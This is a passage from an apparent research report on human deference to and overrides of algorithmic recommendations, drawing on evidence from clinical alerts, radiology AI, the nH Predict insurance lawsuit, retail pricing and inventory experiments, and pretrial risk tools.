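These alerts are unusually easy to study because each one appears after the doctor has made her own decision and conflicts with it. The share of alerts that doctors accept is therefore roughly the deference rate. It misses only the cases where doctors avoid a drug because they expect an alert.

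Doctors defer very little to algorithmic advice, as measured by how often they override alerts. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* gives override rates of 49 to 96 percent across health systems, with a median of 87 percent for drug interaction alerts. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* reports that doctors at one hospital overrode 92 percent of 7,098 interaction alerts. Early studies had found rates of 58 to 95 percent, and more recent ones found 91 to 96 percent. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, published in 2026, still describes rates above 90 percent. All these rates are percentages of alerts, not prescriptions. The 7,098 alerts came from 92,272 orders, so doctors overrode the software on at most about 7 percent of orders.

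Overriding an alert is often the right decision. *Using shared clinical decision support* describes a large academic medical centre where doctors and other staff received an average of 48 alerts per admission. Reviewers later judged 92 percent of these alerts clinically insignificant, so staff who responded correctly to every alert would have overridden 92 percent. The centre withdrew the system and redesigned it with more selective criteria, which cut the number of alerts by 75 percent and made staff more willing to accept them.

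In practice, few people sort 48 alerts so carefully. Overriding can become a habit, as *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts* points out, and doctors then miss the few warnings that could prevent harm. Such a doctor still has authority over the order, but her high override rate doesn't show whether she would resist good advice.

Doctors accept some alerts much more often than others. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers warnings about common painkillers for patients whose genes make them slow to break these drugs down. Between 2020 and 2024, doctors overrode 37 percent of 2,361 alerts. They overrode 60 percent when the patient had taken such a painkiller before, but only about 4 percent when the patient had not. A doctor who knows that a patient has already tolerated a drug has a reason to ignore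 the warning. The override rate also varied by specialty, from 4 percent in emergency medicine to 57 percent in rheumatology.

*The Reasons for Physicians and Pharmacists' Acceptance of Clinical Support Systems* analysed 46,212 medication alerts in Saudi Arabia and found that physicians overrode only 22 to 29 percent, depending on the type of visit. Physicians could override the alerts in all these places, so the wide range of rates probably has more to do with the alerts, the patients and local habits than with how strongly physicians guard their authority.

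### Radiologists with a second opinion

A drug alert usually applies a simple rule, while an AI tool that reads medical images gives an opinion on the question the radiologist is trying to answer. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz (2023) ran an experiment that varied whether professional radiologists saw an AI's predictions and whether they saw contextual information, such as the patient's clinical history. On average, the contextual information improved the radiologists' performance, but the AI's predictions did not.

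Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight compared with their own reading, and they treated the two as independent evidence. Suppose a faint shadow on an X-ray makes a radiologist suspect pneumonia and also leads the AI to report a high probability of it. The AI's answer adds little, because it rests on something she has already seen. If she counts it as separate evidence, she will become too confident.

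The researchers conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, it is usually better to assign a case to either a radiologist or the AI than to a radiologist assisted by AI. The AI would then decide some cases without a radiologist. This is a bigger change than asking radiologists to approve the AI's recommendations, and the experiment suggests that their approval might not improve decisions much.

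An experiment can show how radiologists weigh a prediction, but not how they use a tool over months of ordinary work. Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, studied radiologists in three departments of a large American hospital who used AI tools to diagnose breast cancer, diagnose lung cancer and estimate bone age. In all three departments, the tools often disagreed with the radiologist's first judgement without giving reasons, which left the radiologist less certain.

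Lebovitz and colleagues studied three departments that had formally adopted AI. Only the radiologists diagnosing lung cancer consistently used the AI's results in their final judgements. They took the time to work out how a result might fit with what they knew, which the researchers call "AI interrogation practices". The other two departments didn't do this, and the AI's results did not become part of their decisions. Because the departments used different tools for different tasks, the study cannot show that interrogation would have worked equally well in all of them. It does show why a hospital's purchase of an AI tool is poor evidence of who makes its diagnoses.

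### Software that assigns the readers

AI can also affect a diagnosis by changing how many clinicians examine a scan. Breast screening programmes in several European countries have two radiologists read each mammogram (breast X-ray). In Sweden's MASAI trial, software scored mammograms from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*. Mammograms in the comparison group received the standard two readings.

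Radiologists still interpreted the images, but the score determined how much of their attention each woman received. An override rate would not capture this, because a second radiologist cannot disagree about images they never receive. The same problem arises with job applicants whom software screens out.

*Augmentation or erosion?* summarises the trial's interim safety analysis of 80,033 women, which found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without it, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. In a later analysis, the figures were 6.4 and 5.0. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that the increase came with 44 percent less reading work and no significant rise in false positives. For every 100 women, that reduces 200 readings to 112, enough for one reading each and a second for about 12 of them.

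Finding more cancers is not always a benefit, because some would never have caused harm. The latest results therefore include interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds after a woman gets a normal result. There were 12 percent fewer with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers designed the trial to test whether AI was no worse on this measure, not whether it was better. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, was 6.7 percentage points higher with AI, a statistically significant difference. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening cleared, was 98.5 percent in both groups.

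MASAI does not show how much of the improvement came from how readers were allocated. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* notes that the software also gave the radiologists decision support while they read. The article also describes another study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read every image without seeing the AI's result and the AI acted as a third reader. A case went to a consensus meeting if the AI's score exceeded a set limit, even if neither radiologist had flagged it. The AI could therefore prompt a discussion, but it couldn't remove a reader or influence the first two readings.

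When software assigns the readers, updating it can change the assignments. *Performance across different versions* compared two versions on Norwegian mammograms. The older one gave the top score to 87.1 percent of the cancers that screening had found, and the newer one to 93.5 percent. Under the MASAI rule, an update would change which women get a second reader, even if the clinic never reconsidered its policy. Both versions gave the top score to only about 45 percent of interval cancers, so most women with these cancers would have had a single reader.

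### A warning that clinicians must acknowledge

The best field evidence on generative AI advice in clinics comes from Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Nairobi. Its clinical officers have three years of training and a one-year internship, and they handle everything from infections to chronic disease. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) tested AI Consult, a tool that uses OpenAI's GPT-4o language model to look for mistakes. OpenAI funded the study, and several of its employees co-wrote the paper. Penda randomly gave the tool to half the clinicians in each clinic, and the study covered 39,849 visits.

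AI Consult runs whenever a clinician finishes an important part of the patient's record, such as the diagnosis or the medications. It shows a green tick if it finds no problem and a yellow bell, which the clinician may ignore, if it finds a moderate concern. If the concern is serious, it shows a red message that the clinician must view and acknowledge before continuing. The clinician can then change the decision or leave it as it is.

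Penda reached this design by trial and error. An earlier version gave advice only when clinicians clicked a button, which they did in about 60 percent of visits. Penda also considered running the check when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then clinicians had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to change it. In early tests, red messages appeared too often for incomplete medical histories, so Penda relaxed the threshold. Many of the tool's alerts were reasonable, but acting on all of them would have changed the clinics' routine too much.

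To measure how clinicians responded, Penda counted the visits "left in red", where the tool's last check of some part of the record still showed a serious problem. For clinicians without the tool, the software recorded warnings without displaying them, so the researchers could also see how often those clinicians' visits were left in red.

At first, the warnings made little difference. In both groups, 35 to 40 percent of visits ended with a serious (red) warning. Penda then had respected colleagues coach the clinicians, and told each clinician their own rate and how it compared with everyone else's. The rate fell to 20 percent among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40 percent in the other group.

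That half is a rough counterpart to the deference rate of about 20 percent for judges in Dane County and Kentucky, but it probably overstates how often clinicians changed their minds. Some only needed to add missing information, such as vital signs. Others had learned to avoid the warning, since the share of visits whose first check was red fell from 45 to 35 percent. A colonoscopy study raises the opposite concern, that doctors lose skill when they get used to AI. Management changed how often clinicians used their right to refuse, although the right itself stayed the same.

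Independent physicians who reviewed the records without knowing which clinicians had the tool found 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors in the AI group. They found a treatment error in 68 percent of visits where the final treatment check was red, compared with 34 percent where it was green, so clinicians who ignored a red treatment warning were usually wrong to do so. For the choice of diagnostic tests, the check's colour did not predict errors.

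Reviewers saw only the written record, so some of the improvement may reflect better notes instead of better care. Two reviewers of the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error. Eight days after their visits, 3.8 percent of patients in the AI group who answered a follow-up call said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3 percent in the other group, a difference that was not statistically significant.

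### When a prediction becomes a target

The main dispute about insurers concerns nH Predict, a tool from UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth. Many older Americans get their public health insurance through Medicare Advantage plans, which private companies run. After a hospital stay, some patients need post-acute care, such as rehabilitation in a nursing facility. The tool estimates how many days of this care a patient should need by comparing the patient with about six million others in a database, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, an article in the newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered that is critical of insurers.

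Patients with the same estimated stay can recover at very different speeds. If similar patients stayed 20 days on average, some may have needed 10 and others 35. A clinician can use the estimate to plan a discharge and still keep a patient who recovers slowly for longer. The dispute is about whether UnitedHealth's staff were free to do that.

The health news outlet STAT reported that employees had little freedom to depart from the algorithm's projections. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*, STAT said internal documents showed that managers had set a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1 percent of the days the algorithm projected, or about five hours for a 20-day projection. If the goal applied to an employee's average instead of to each patient, she could approve a longer stay for one patient only if others had shorter stays. HEALTH CARE un-covered adds that the target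 was for 2023 and that staff who missed it risked discipline. No court has ruled on whether these claims are true.

UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes decisions. A spokesperson for Optum, the UnitedHealth business that includes naviHealth, said the tool is "used as a guide" to help inform providers and families about the care a patient may need. According to Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, the spokesperson also said that coverage decisions depend on Medicare's criteria and the plan's terms, and that the lawsuit "has no merit".

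Penda also measured how closely its staff followed software, so such a measure doesn't prove that software makes the decisions. But Penda's clinicians could respond to a warning in several ways, and Penda encouraged them to respond through coaching and comparisons with colleagues. The alleged UnitedHealth target would have set the number of days patients stayed, and staff would have been punished for missing it. Under such a rule, employees could be formally allowed to override the prediction but have almost no practical chance to do so. The managers who chose the target would then have much of the real authority over how long patients stayed.

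### The case against UnitedHealth

In November 2023, families of former patients sued UnitedHealth in federal court in Minnesota, alleging that the company used the nH Predict algorithm in place of doctors' judgement. The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man who fractured his leg and ankle. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of his rehabilitation, and that his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

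UnitedHealth's plan documents said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would decide insurance claims. In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed several state-law claims but allowed the plaintiffs to argue that the company had broken this promise, without ruling on whether it had.

A second ruling, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents about how nH Predict works, whether its developers designed it to replace physicians' decisions, how the company rewarded the staff who recommended post-acute care, and how its internal AI Review Board oversaw the tool. UnitedHealth may withhold the source code and underlying data. The court left the question of whether nH Predict determined coverage for later in the case.

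The order cites a Senate investigation which reported that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-acute care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The company brought in a contractor, with its staff and procedures, along with the tool, so the tool's share of the rise is unknown. UnitedHealth also told the court that thousands of employees had taken part in decisions to end coverage. That is consistent with its account that people decided, but also with the plaintiffs' account if those people had to follow the tool's projection.

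The case is still far from a verdict. In May 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December to ask to represent a whole class of patients, and set December 2027 as the trial-ready date. These dates may have changed. On 1 September, the judge allowed UnitedHealth to amend its answer to the complaint, moved a deadline for the plaintiffs' experts to 14 October and told both sides to propose new dates for other steps, according to the court's *Scheduling Order* (2026).

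UnitedHealth wanted to amend its answer to add a defence based on the filed-rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits over prices that a company has filed with a regulator. The defence matters because the plaintiffs argue in *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) that members overpaid for their plans, since they did not receive the human review UnitedHealth had promised. On that theory, even a member who never had a claim denied could have lost money.

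### Appeals as overrides

A patient's successful appeal overrides the insurer's denial from outside the organization. The complaint alleges that UnitedHealth lost about 90 percent of appeals, but that only about 0.2 percent of patients appealed. Social media posts have misreported the first figure as a "90 percent error rate" for the AI. Even if the figure is accurate, it doesn't show how many of the unappealed denials were wrong, because patients with strong cases are more likely to appeal.

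*Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), a report by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), covers a related decision, whether to admit a patient to a skilled nursing facility. In June 2024, the 19 Medicare Advantage organizations it examined denied 12 percent of requests. Patients and their providers appealed 18 percent of the denials, and the insurers reversed 95 percent of the denials that were appealed. Out of 1,000 requests, that means 120 denials, about 22 appeals and about 20 reversals. Roughly 100 denials stood, nearly all because nobody appealed.

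The contractor naviHealth handled half of the requests and denied 14 percent of them, compared with 11 percent for insurers that handled requests themselves and 9 percent for other contractors. Insurers reversed 97 percent of the naviHealth denials that patients appealed. HHS OIG concludes from this high reversal rate that some patients were initially refused care they needed. The findings are evidence about naviHealth's decisions but not about nH Predict, which the HHS OIG summary does not mention. They also concern admission, whereas the lawsuit is mainly about how long care should last.

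UnitedHealth also denies a lot of care without nH Predict, evidently through its own policies. TechTarget's *Top Medicare Advantage plans deny up to 80% of rehab requests* reports that UnitedHealth refused 66 percent of requests for inpatient rehabilitation facilities and 71 percent for long-term care hospitals in June 2024. The Minnesota court found that naviHealth does not use nH Predict for either kind of facility. These services have different admission criteria, so their denial rates can't be compared directly with those for nursing facilities.

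Other insurers face similar accusations. BenefitsPRO (2025) reports that a federal judge allowed part of a lawsuit over Humana's use of nH Predict to proceed. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered, a complaint against Cigna alleges that a system called PxDx let doctors deny claims in batches, at about one per second. If this is true, the doctors signed the denials but could not have read the files. *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026) reports that members asked a California court on 30 October 2026 to let them sue on behalf of 3 million people.

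## Who decides in warehouses, shops and supply chains run on algorithmic recommendations?

Retailers and warehouses make many small decisions, such as which brake pads to stock, whether to cut the price of a shirt this week, or which box to pack an order in. They soon see the results in sales and earnings. They can also carry out managers' overrides of an algorithm's recommendations in some places, ignore them in others and compare the results, which a court or hospital could hardly justify doing.

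This comparison avoids much of the problem of missing outcomes in bail and lending, because a store in one town can keep stocking a spark plug after a store in another town has dropped it.

### Ignoring the buyers at random

FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance* describes a car-parts retailer that supplies nearly half a million parts, but whose average store has room for only about 25,000. A model recommends what thousands of stores should stock, and a handful of managers can override its recommendations.

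Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power*, tested overrides at a retailer in the same trade. Its tool flagged poorly selling products for removal to free shelf space, and the company's buyers could veto a removal. They vetoed more than half, according to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021). In a 12-month trial covering more than 30,000 products, the retailer honoured the vetoes in some stores and ignored them in others chosen at random.

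On average, the buyers' vetoes reduced profitability by 5.77 percent, but for products new to the market they raised it by more than 23 percent. The average was negative because most car parts are well established or in decline, and buyers did worse than the tool on both groups.

The tool has no sales history for a new part, but a buyer can ask the manufacturer about demand for it. During a car's warranty period, owners get replacement parts from dealers, who order them from manufacturers such as Bosch. The manufacturer therefore knows which parts are in demand before independent shops sell many of them. Buyers told the researchers they often had such conversations with suppliers. This explanation fits the results, but the experiment did not test it directly.

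*Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics*, which summarises research at a large retailer, reports that managers improved forecasts when historical data were scarce or conditions uncertain, but could make them worse when stakeholders pressured them or their incentives were misaligned. A friendly supplier could give a manager good information but also press the manager to keep its products on the shelf.

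### Changing the forecast instead of the answer

The buyers in the first experiment could only accept or reject the tool's output. In a later experiment, reported in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, merchants at a spare-parts chain could change the sales forecast that an inventory algorithm then used to calculate how much to stock. Their changes raised profitability by an average of 4.92 percent compared with full automation.

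A merchant who changes a forecast may correct an error or add a new one. Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele separate the two effects. Let ε be the algorithm's error and η the merchant's change. The change then alters the variance of the forecast error by

variance of η + 2 × covariance of ε and η.

The first term is always positive, because any change adds noise. The second is negative if merchants tend to lower forecasts that are too high and raise those that are too low. In this experiment, the first term was 2,361 and the second was -4,130, for a net reduction of about 1,768. Merchants with useful knowledge could still have made the forecasts worse by changing too many of them without good reason.

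The experiment covered 17,476 products and 24 merchants. For new products, the merchants' changes to the forecasts cut the average squared error by about 60 percent. Merchants also changed the forecasts for about 80 percent of established products, but this made almost no difference to accuracy on average. The fifth of products with the highest gross margins accounted for about 97 percent of the net gain in profit, while changes to some low-margin products reduced profits. The chain could probably have kept nearly all the benefit by asking merchants to review far fewer products.

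The choice of products may explain part of the difference between the two experiments. The first covered only products that the tool recommended removing, while the second also covered decisions to add products to stores. Correcting a forecast keeps the rest of the algorithm's calculation, whereas a veto discards it, but the experiments don't establish that people should correct a model's inputs and leave its outputs alone.

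Other companies' planners have done less well at adjusting forecasts. *Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025) combined about 147,000 forecasts from six studies of demand planning, the work of estimating how much customers will buy. Planners' adjustments typically improved accuracy and reduced bias for just over half of products. Raising a forecast was more likely to make it worse, while lowering it usually helped, especially when the cut was large. Fildes and colleagues found only weak evidence that planners made good use of information the software lacked. Planners seemed to respond instead to irrelevant or less informative cues.

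### Zara's managers and their old rule

The fashion chain Zara holds clearance sales at the end of each season. One manager per country decides every week how far to cut the price of each category of clothes. In 2008, Zara tested a system that forecast demand and recommended the prices that would bring in the most revenue. Clearance revenue rose by 5.8 percent in the two pilot countries, so Zara extended the system to the rest and expected managers to follow it.

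Managers setting Zara's sale prices often overrode the algorithm's recommendations. *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) reports that in the winter 2010 sale, managers accepted the recommended price in 61.0 percent of decisions in countries where Zara owned the stores, and in 46.4 percent where a franchise company ran them. The system advised leaving the price unchanged in at least half of all cases, while the median cut that managers chose was about 20 percent.

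Pay doesn't seem to explain the disagreement, since managers earned more when they brought in more revenue. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca trace it to the rule managers used before the system arrived, which was to cut a price if the stock would otherwise outlast the sale. The system sometimes recommended leaving some clothes unsold because a higher price on the rest would earn more. That looked wrong to managers who had learned to watch their stock run down. In countries with Zara's own stores, each extra week that the stock would last was associated with a 2.3 percent increase in the probability of an override.

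The old rule had also saved effort, because company policy required categories to stay together once they had the same price, so a manager who merged two had one less decision to make every week. Managers of Zara's own stores overrode the system more often when they had more prices to set, probably because they usually coped by merging categories. This runs against Aghion and Tirole's model, in which an overloaded superior defers more. Franchise managers, however, showed a weak tendency to leave the extra work to the system.

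Zara changed what managers saw on the screen instead of ordering them to comply. The original display had copied the old reports, which emphasised stock and speed of sales. Zara first added the revenue figure that the system was trying to maximise, but this had no significant effect on how often managers followed the system's recommendations. It then added a reference point so that managers could tell whether their revenue figure was good. With both changes, franchise managers' acceptance rate rose by 9.5 percentage points.

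Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca point out that managers would have chosen an unknown share of the accepted prices anyway. Still, the acceptance rates show that managers kept a great deal of real authority over prices, though the pilot suggests that Zara would have earned more if managers had used that authority less.

Managers can also resist a system by choosing when to order. *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022) reports that store managers often delayed an order when the software recommended one, and rushed to order when it did not. A company that compared only order quantities would miss this.

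### Prices that take effect unless someone objects

At Zara, a manager had to confirm each price, whereas at Zalando, a large European online fashion retailer, the algorithm's price takes effect unless a category manager replaces it. These managers specialise in an area such as men's outdoor sportswear and may notice a trend before it shows up in the data. They can only lower a price, and they apply the same discount in every country, while the algorithm sets a separate discount for each one.

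*Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports that managers' interventions at Zalando accounted for about 7 percent of daily prices, 15 percent of revenue and 7 percent of profits during the period studied. An average product category contains about 39,000 products, so most prices would stand even if a manager spent all week looking for mistakes. The lower rate of intervention than at Zara therefore does not show that Zalando's managers trusted the software more.

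Huelden and colleagues, three of whom worked at Zalando, ran two experiments in which the company secretly blocked some of the managers' discounts. The first lasted 15 days and covered about 33,000 products in 12 countries. To limit the commercial risk, it included only the half of the discounts that looked worst, judged by the company's predicted difference in profit margin between the algorithm's price and the manager's. Blocking them raised prices by about 30 percent and cut revenue by 60 percent, but raised profit by 237 percent. For profit to grow that much while revenue fell, profit must have been small to begin with.

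The second experiment covered 650,000 products in eight countries for 13 days and blocked every discount in the treatment group. Among the products that managers had tried to discount, revenue fell by 38 percent and profit did not change significantly. Blocking the better half of the managers' discounts, as ranked by the same measure, reduced profit, while blocking the worse half seemed to raise it, though not by a statistically significant amount.

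A price cut that looks unprofitable after two weeks may spare the company a deeper one later in the season, but neither experiment lasted long enough to test this.

Huelden and colleagues suggest using the measure to block poor interventions and let good ones through. The manager would then propose and the software would approve, reversing the roles of the loan officer and his software in the opening example. At present, pricing managers approve the software's discounts in batches of up to thousands of products, checking only whether the overall level of discounting suits the country.

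Using software to evaluate overrides is risky because its predictions rely on the company's data. If a manager offers a discount because she has noticed a trend missing from that data, the software may wrongly rate the discount as a mistake. The experiments show that the measure sorts discounts reasonably well on average, but not that it correctly rates those based on new information, which are the main reason for keeping the manager.

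### An algorithm that predicts overrides

In the warehouses of the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, an algorithm prescribes which items packers should put in which box, and in what order, to waste as little space as possible. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription*, found that packers departed from these instructions for 5.8 percent of packages. Sometimes a packer had information the algorithm lacked and a better solution. In other cases, the packer could not or would not follow a complicated arrangement exactly. About three quarters of the changes were to a larger box, according to slides by Imdahl, and switching increased packing time by about 50 percent.

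Researchers designed an algorithm for Alibaba that predicted which packages a worker was likely to move to a larger box and adjusted the instructions for those packages in advance, rather than training packers or penalising them for switching. In a randomized experiment, this reduced switching from 29.5 to 23.8 percent of the targeted packages and shortened their average packing time by 4.5 percent. *New algorithm predicts and adjusts to human decision-making* (Miller, 2020) reports an estimate that the change could save Alibaba more than $2.6 million a year.

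The override rate fell at Alibaba because the software's designers brought its recommendations closer to what packers would have done, not because packers had become more deferential. A falling override rate can therefore mean either that workers are deferring more to the software or that its designers have adapted it to the workers.

The packers gained influence as a group, because their habits changed the algorithm's instructions. They could also still switch boxes, and did so for nearly a quarter of the targeted packages. But they influenced the instructions only through data on their behavior. Researchers and managers decided which habits to accommodate and how much extra box space to accept in return for speed. A skilled packer who could have fitted everything into the smaller box may now be told to use a larger one because her colleagues could not. She can still switch boxes, but has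 no more say than before over how the algorithm works.

A company can also copy an individual employee's judgement. In *Automating the B2B Salesperson Pricing Decisions*, Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer studied an aluminium retailer whose salespeople set prices for business customers. They used past transactions to build a model of each salesperson's pricing, then showed salespeople their own model's recommendations. The salespeople could adjust their prices in response. According to a summary by Huelden and colleagues, profits increased. One plausible reason is that a model applies a person's usual policy more consistently than the person does.

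*Automation, Decision Making and Business to Business Pricing*, a dissertation on the same work, proposes a hybrid that leaves decisions needing human judgement to the salesperson. It presents the preservation of individual knowledge as an advantage. The company does benefit, because keeping the knowledge no longer depends entirely on the salesperson staying. But the same change could weaken her authority, which came partly from the company having to ask her.

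Demand planners' role may change in a similar way. *A Planner-centric Approach to Judgmental Forecasting* (Van Hove, 2024) describes research by Brau and colleagues on "integrative judgment learning", which builds planners' judgement into the model. It produced better forecasts than letting planners adjust the model's output, both in the laboratory and in most field cases. Fildes and colleagues likewise improved forecasts by correcting planners' adjustments for bias. Both approaches use the planner's number as an input to a calculation instead of as the final decision.

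### From buying to auditing at Amazon

Amazon changed the work of its retail buyers more drastically. Its vendor managers used to forecast demand for a brand's products, decide how many to order and negotiate the price. According to TheWrap's *How Amazon Uses AI to Automate Work at Its Corporate Headquarters*, an excerpt from a book by the journalist Alex Kantrowitz, senior leaders began asking in 2012 whether people needed to do these tasks. At first, the software's predictions appeared in the managers' tools as advice. In 2015, the programme became known as "Hands off the Wheel", and leaders soon set high targets for the share of actions that software should complete without human involvement.

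Vendor managers could still override the software, for example by increasing an order when a brand told them about a coming advertising campaign. But *Amazon began automating warehouses a while ago* (Los Angeles Times, 2018), a Bloomberg report based largely on accounts from current and former employees, describes how Amazon increasingly discouraged such changes as the software became more accurate. Managers had to justify each change, and some changes needed a category manager's approval.

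Another excerpt from the book, TheWrap's *Instead of mass firings, the company assigned displaced workers*, describes vendor managers as having become "more auditors than doers". Ralf Herbrich, Amazon's former director of machine learning, said that they had moved from choosing how many units to buy to finding out which inputs to the algorithm were wrong. In one case, the system failed to forecast sales of basic products such as white socks. A review found 58,000 colour categories in the data, many of them created by misspellings, and the forecasts recovered once Amazon standardised the colours.

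An employee who corrects an input to Amazon's forecasting system, such as a misspelling of "white", can affect far more orders than a buyer could have placed by hand. But that employee doesn't decide how many socks Amazon should buy, which depends more on the people who built the system and the leaders who chose its goals.

The number of products also limits what a vendor manager can decide. Herbrich said that each manager once handled a few hundred products and now handled between 10,000 and 100,000, though Amazon said these figures were only an example. Spending one minute on each of 10,000 products would take more than four working weeks. A manager with that many products can look only at the exceptions, and usually has to rely on software to find them.

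These accounts come mostly from interviews and include no override rates or profit comparisons, so they cannot show whether managers' changes were good ones when Amazon began discouraging such changes. Amazon (2020) says the purpose was to automate tasks so that it could move people to new products, not to eliminate jobs. A former vendor manager told Kantrowitz that the staff in some of his friends' categories had shrunk from 12 people to three in two years, and that almost everyone he knew in retail had become a product or program manager.

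The vendor manager's job has not disappeared entirely. An undated Amazon advertisement for a senior vendor manager of baby products lists duties that include strategic negotiations, auditing and responsibility for several categories' profit and loss. If software places most of the routine orders in those categories, the manager is responsible for the results of many purchases she did not choose.

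## Which rules decide when a human must look, and when a human may override?

Amazon's vendor managers looked only at exceptions because they had too many products to check one by one. Many organizations handle the same shortage of time with an escalation rule, which tells staff which cases they must look at. Other rules cover what a person may do with a case, such as whether she can override the recommendation, whose consent she needs and how much extra work an override takes. Managers can use any of these rules to change her real authority without changing her formal right to decide.

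### Two thresholds instead of one

Software can decide every application using a single score threshold. If a second threshold is added, the software approves applications at or above the higher score, refuses those below the lower one and refers the rest to a person. The band from 600 to 640 in the opening example could work this way. In the Swedish MASAI trial, a score similarly determined which mammograms got a second reader.

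Reviews cost money, and they are worth most where the model is least sure which decision is right. Suppose a lender earns 250 on a loan that the borrower repays and loses 1,000 on a default. If the software approves an applicant whose chance of default is p, the expected cost of being wrong is 1,000p. If it refuses her, the expected cost is 250(1 − p), the profit lost when a good borrower goes elsewhere. The software picks the cheaper mistake, so it approves applicants with a default risk below 20 percent. If a loan officer's review would avoid half of the remaining cost, referring the case pays when

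½ × the smaller of 1,000p and 250(1 − p) > cost of a review.

If a review costs 50, the lender should refer applicants with a default risk between 10 and 60 percent. At a cost of 75, the range shrinks to between 15 and 40 percent, and at 100 the lender should refer no one. The right range therefore depends on the cost of an officer's time and how many mistakes the officer would catch, as well as on the model. If officers make the model's decisions worse, as most bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city did, this calculation gives no reason to refer anyone.

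The width of the band also affects the override rate. Suppose 10,000 people apply for a loan. The software approves 6,000, refuses 2,500 and refers 1,500 with a provisional recommendation, which staff reverse in 450 cases. Managers then move the thresholds closer together, which halves the number of referrals. Staff still reverse the same share of the cases they see, but overrides fall from 4.5% to 2.25% of all applications.

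| | Original thresholds | Closer thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Decided automatically | 8,500 | 9,250 |
| Referred to staff | 1,500 | 750 |
| Reversed by staff | 450 | 225 |
| Reversals as a share of referred cases | 30% | 30% |
| Reversals as a share of all applications | 4.5% | 2.25% |

The share of all applications that staff reverse, shown in the last row, has halved because managers took 750 decisions away from them, not because staff became more deferential. Staff might reverse a different proportion of the cases left in the band, since those are the ones where the model is least certain. But even if they reversed 40 percent of the remaining 750, the share of all applications reversed would still fall, to 3 percent. Anyone who tracked only that figure would think staff were overriding less, even though they were reversing a larger proportion of the cases they could still decide.

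### Making disagreement expensive

Rules may discourage staff from overriding a tool even when they see the case. *Overriding (In)justice* (Riley, 2024) draws on interviews with 74 people involved in pretrial work in the United States, 48 of them in Virginia. Virginia's pretrial officers use a tool to calculate a defendant's risk score and pass its recommendation to the judge. They can formally replace the recommendation with their own, but must justify the change to the court in a short paragraph. Under state guidelines, they should also not override more than 15 percent of recommendations.

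Under that limit, an officer who handles 200 recommendations can override 30. If he has used all 30 and disagrees with another, he has a reason to let it through, however strong his evidence. The limit also makes his override rate a poor measure of how often he agrees with the tool. An officer who disagreed with 30 of the 200 recommendations and one who disagreed with 60 but stopped overriding at the limit would both have an override rate of 15 percent.

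Some officers found ways around the limit. They described aggravating or mitigating circumstances in their reports, which could sway the judge without counting as a formal override. One officer told Riley that when a defendant was close to the cutoff, he would change the answers on employment and drug history to see whether the recommendation changed. He sometimes kept the new answer if he thought it was legitimate. The definitions were loose enough to allow this. For example, two officers in the same agency disagreed about whether a defendant needed 20 or 30 hours of work a week to count as employed.

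Riley classifies overrides by whether they follow a formal procedure, leave a record, happen where others can see them, and break an enforceable rule. An agency that restricts only formal overrides may push officers towards methods that leave no trace. Kentucky calculates scores in state-run call centres, which makes the scoring easier to supervise, but its officers still write reports that can persuade a judge to depart from the recommendation.

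The time an override takes can deter people as much as a written rule. Suppose a clerk has eight hours for 40 cases, or 12 minutes each. If accepting a recommendation takes one click and overriding it takes an extra 15 minutes of writing, five overrides take the time of about six other cases. Even if she distrusts the software, she may decide that most disagreements are not worth the time. Requiring a supervisor's consent adds a wait and an awkward conversation, and an adherence target, like the one UnitedHealth allegedly set for rehabilitation stays, can put her job at risk.

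Requiring some effort to override the AI may be useful, since the experiments in bail, hiring and retail found that many overrides made results worse. But the effort also discourages good overrides, and it puts off the busiest staff as much as the least informed. The Chinese small-business lender avoided part of this problem by asking officers for written reasons whether they agreed with the AI or overrode it. Agreeing therefore saved them less work, and the lender could learn from both kinds of decision.

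### Job centres in Poland

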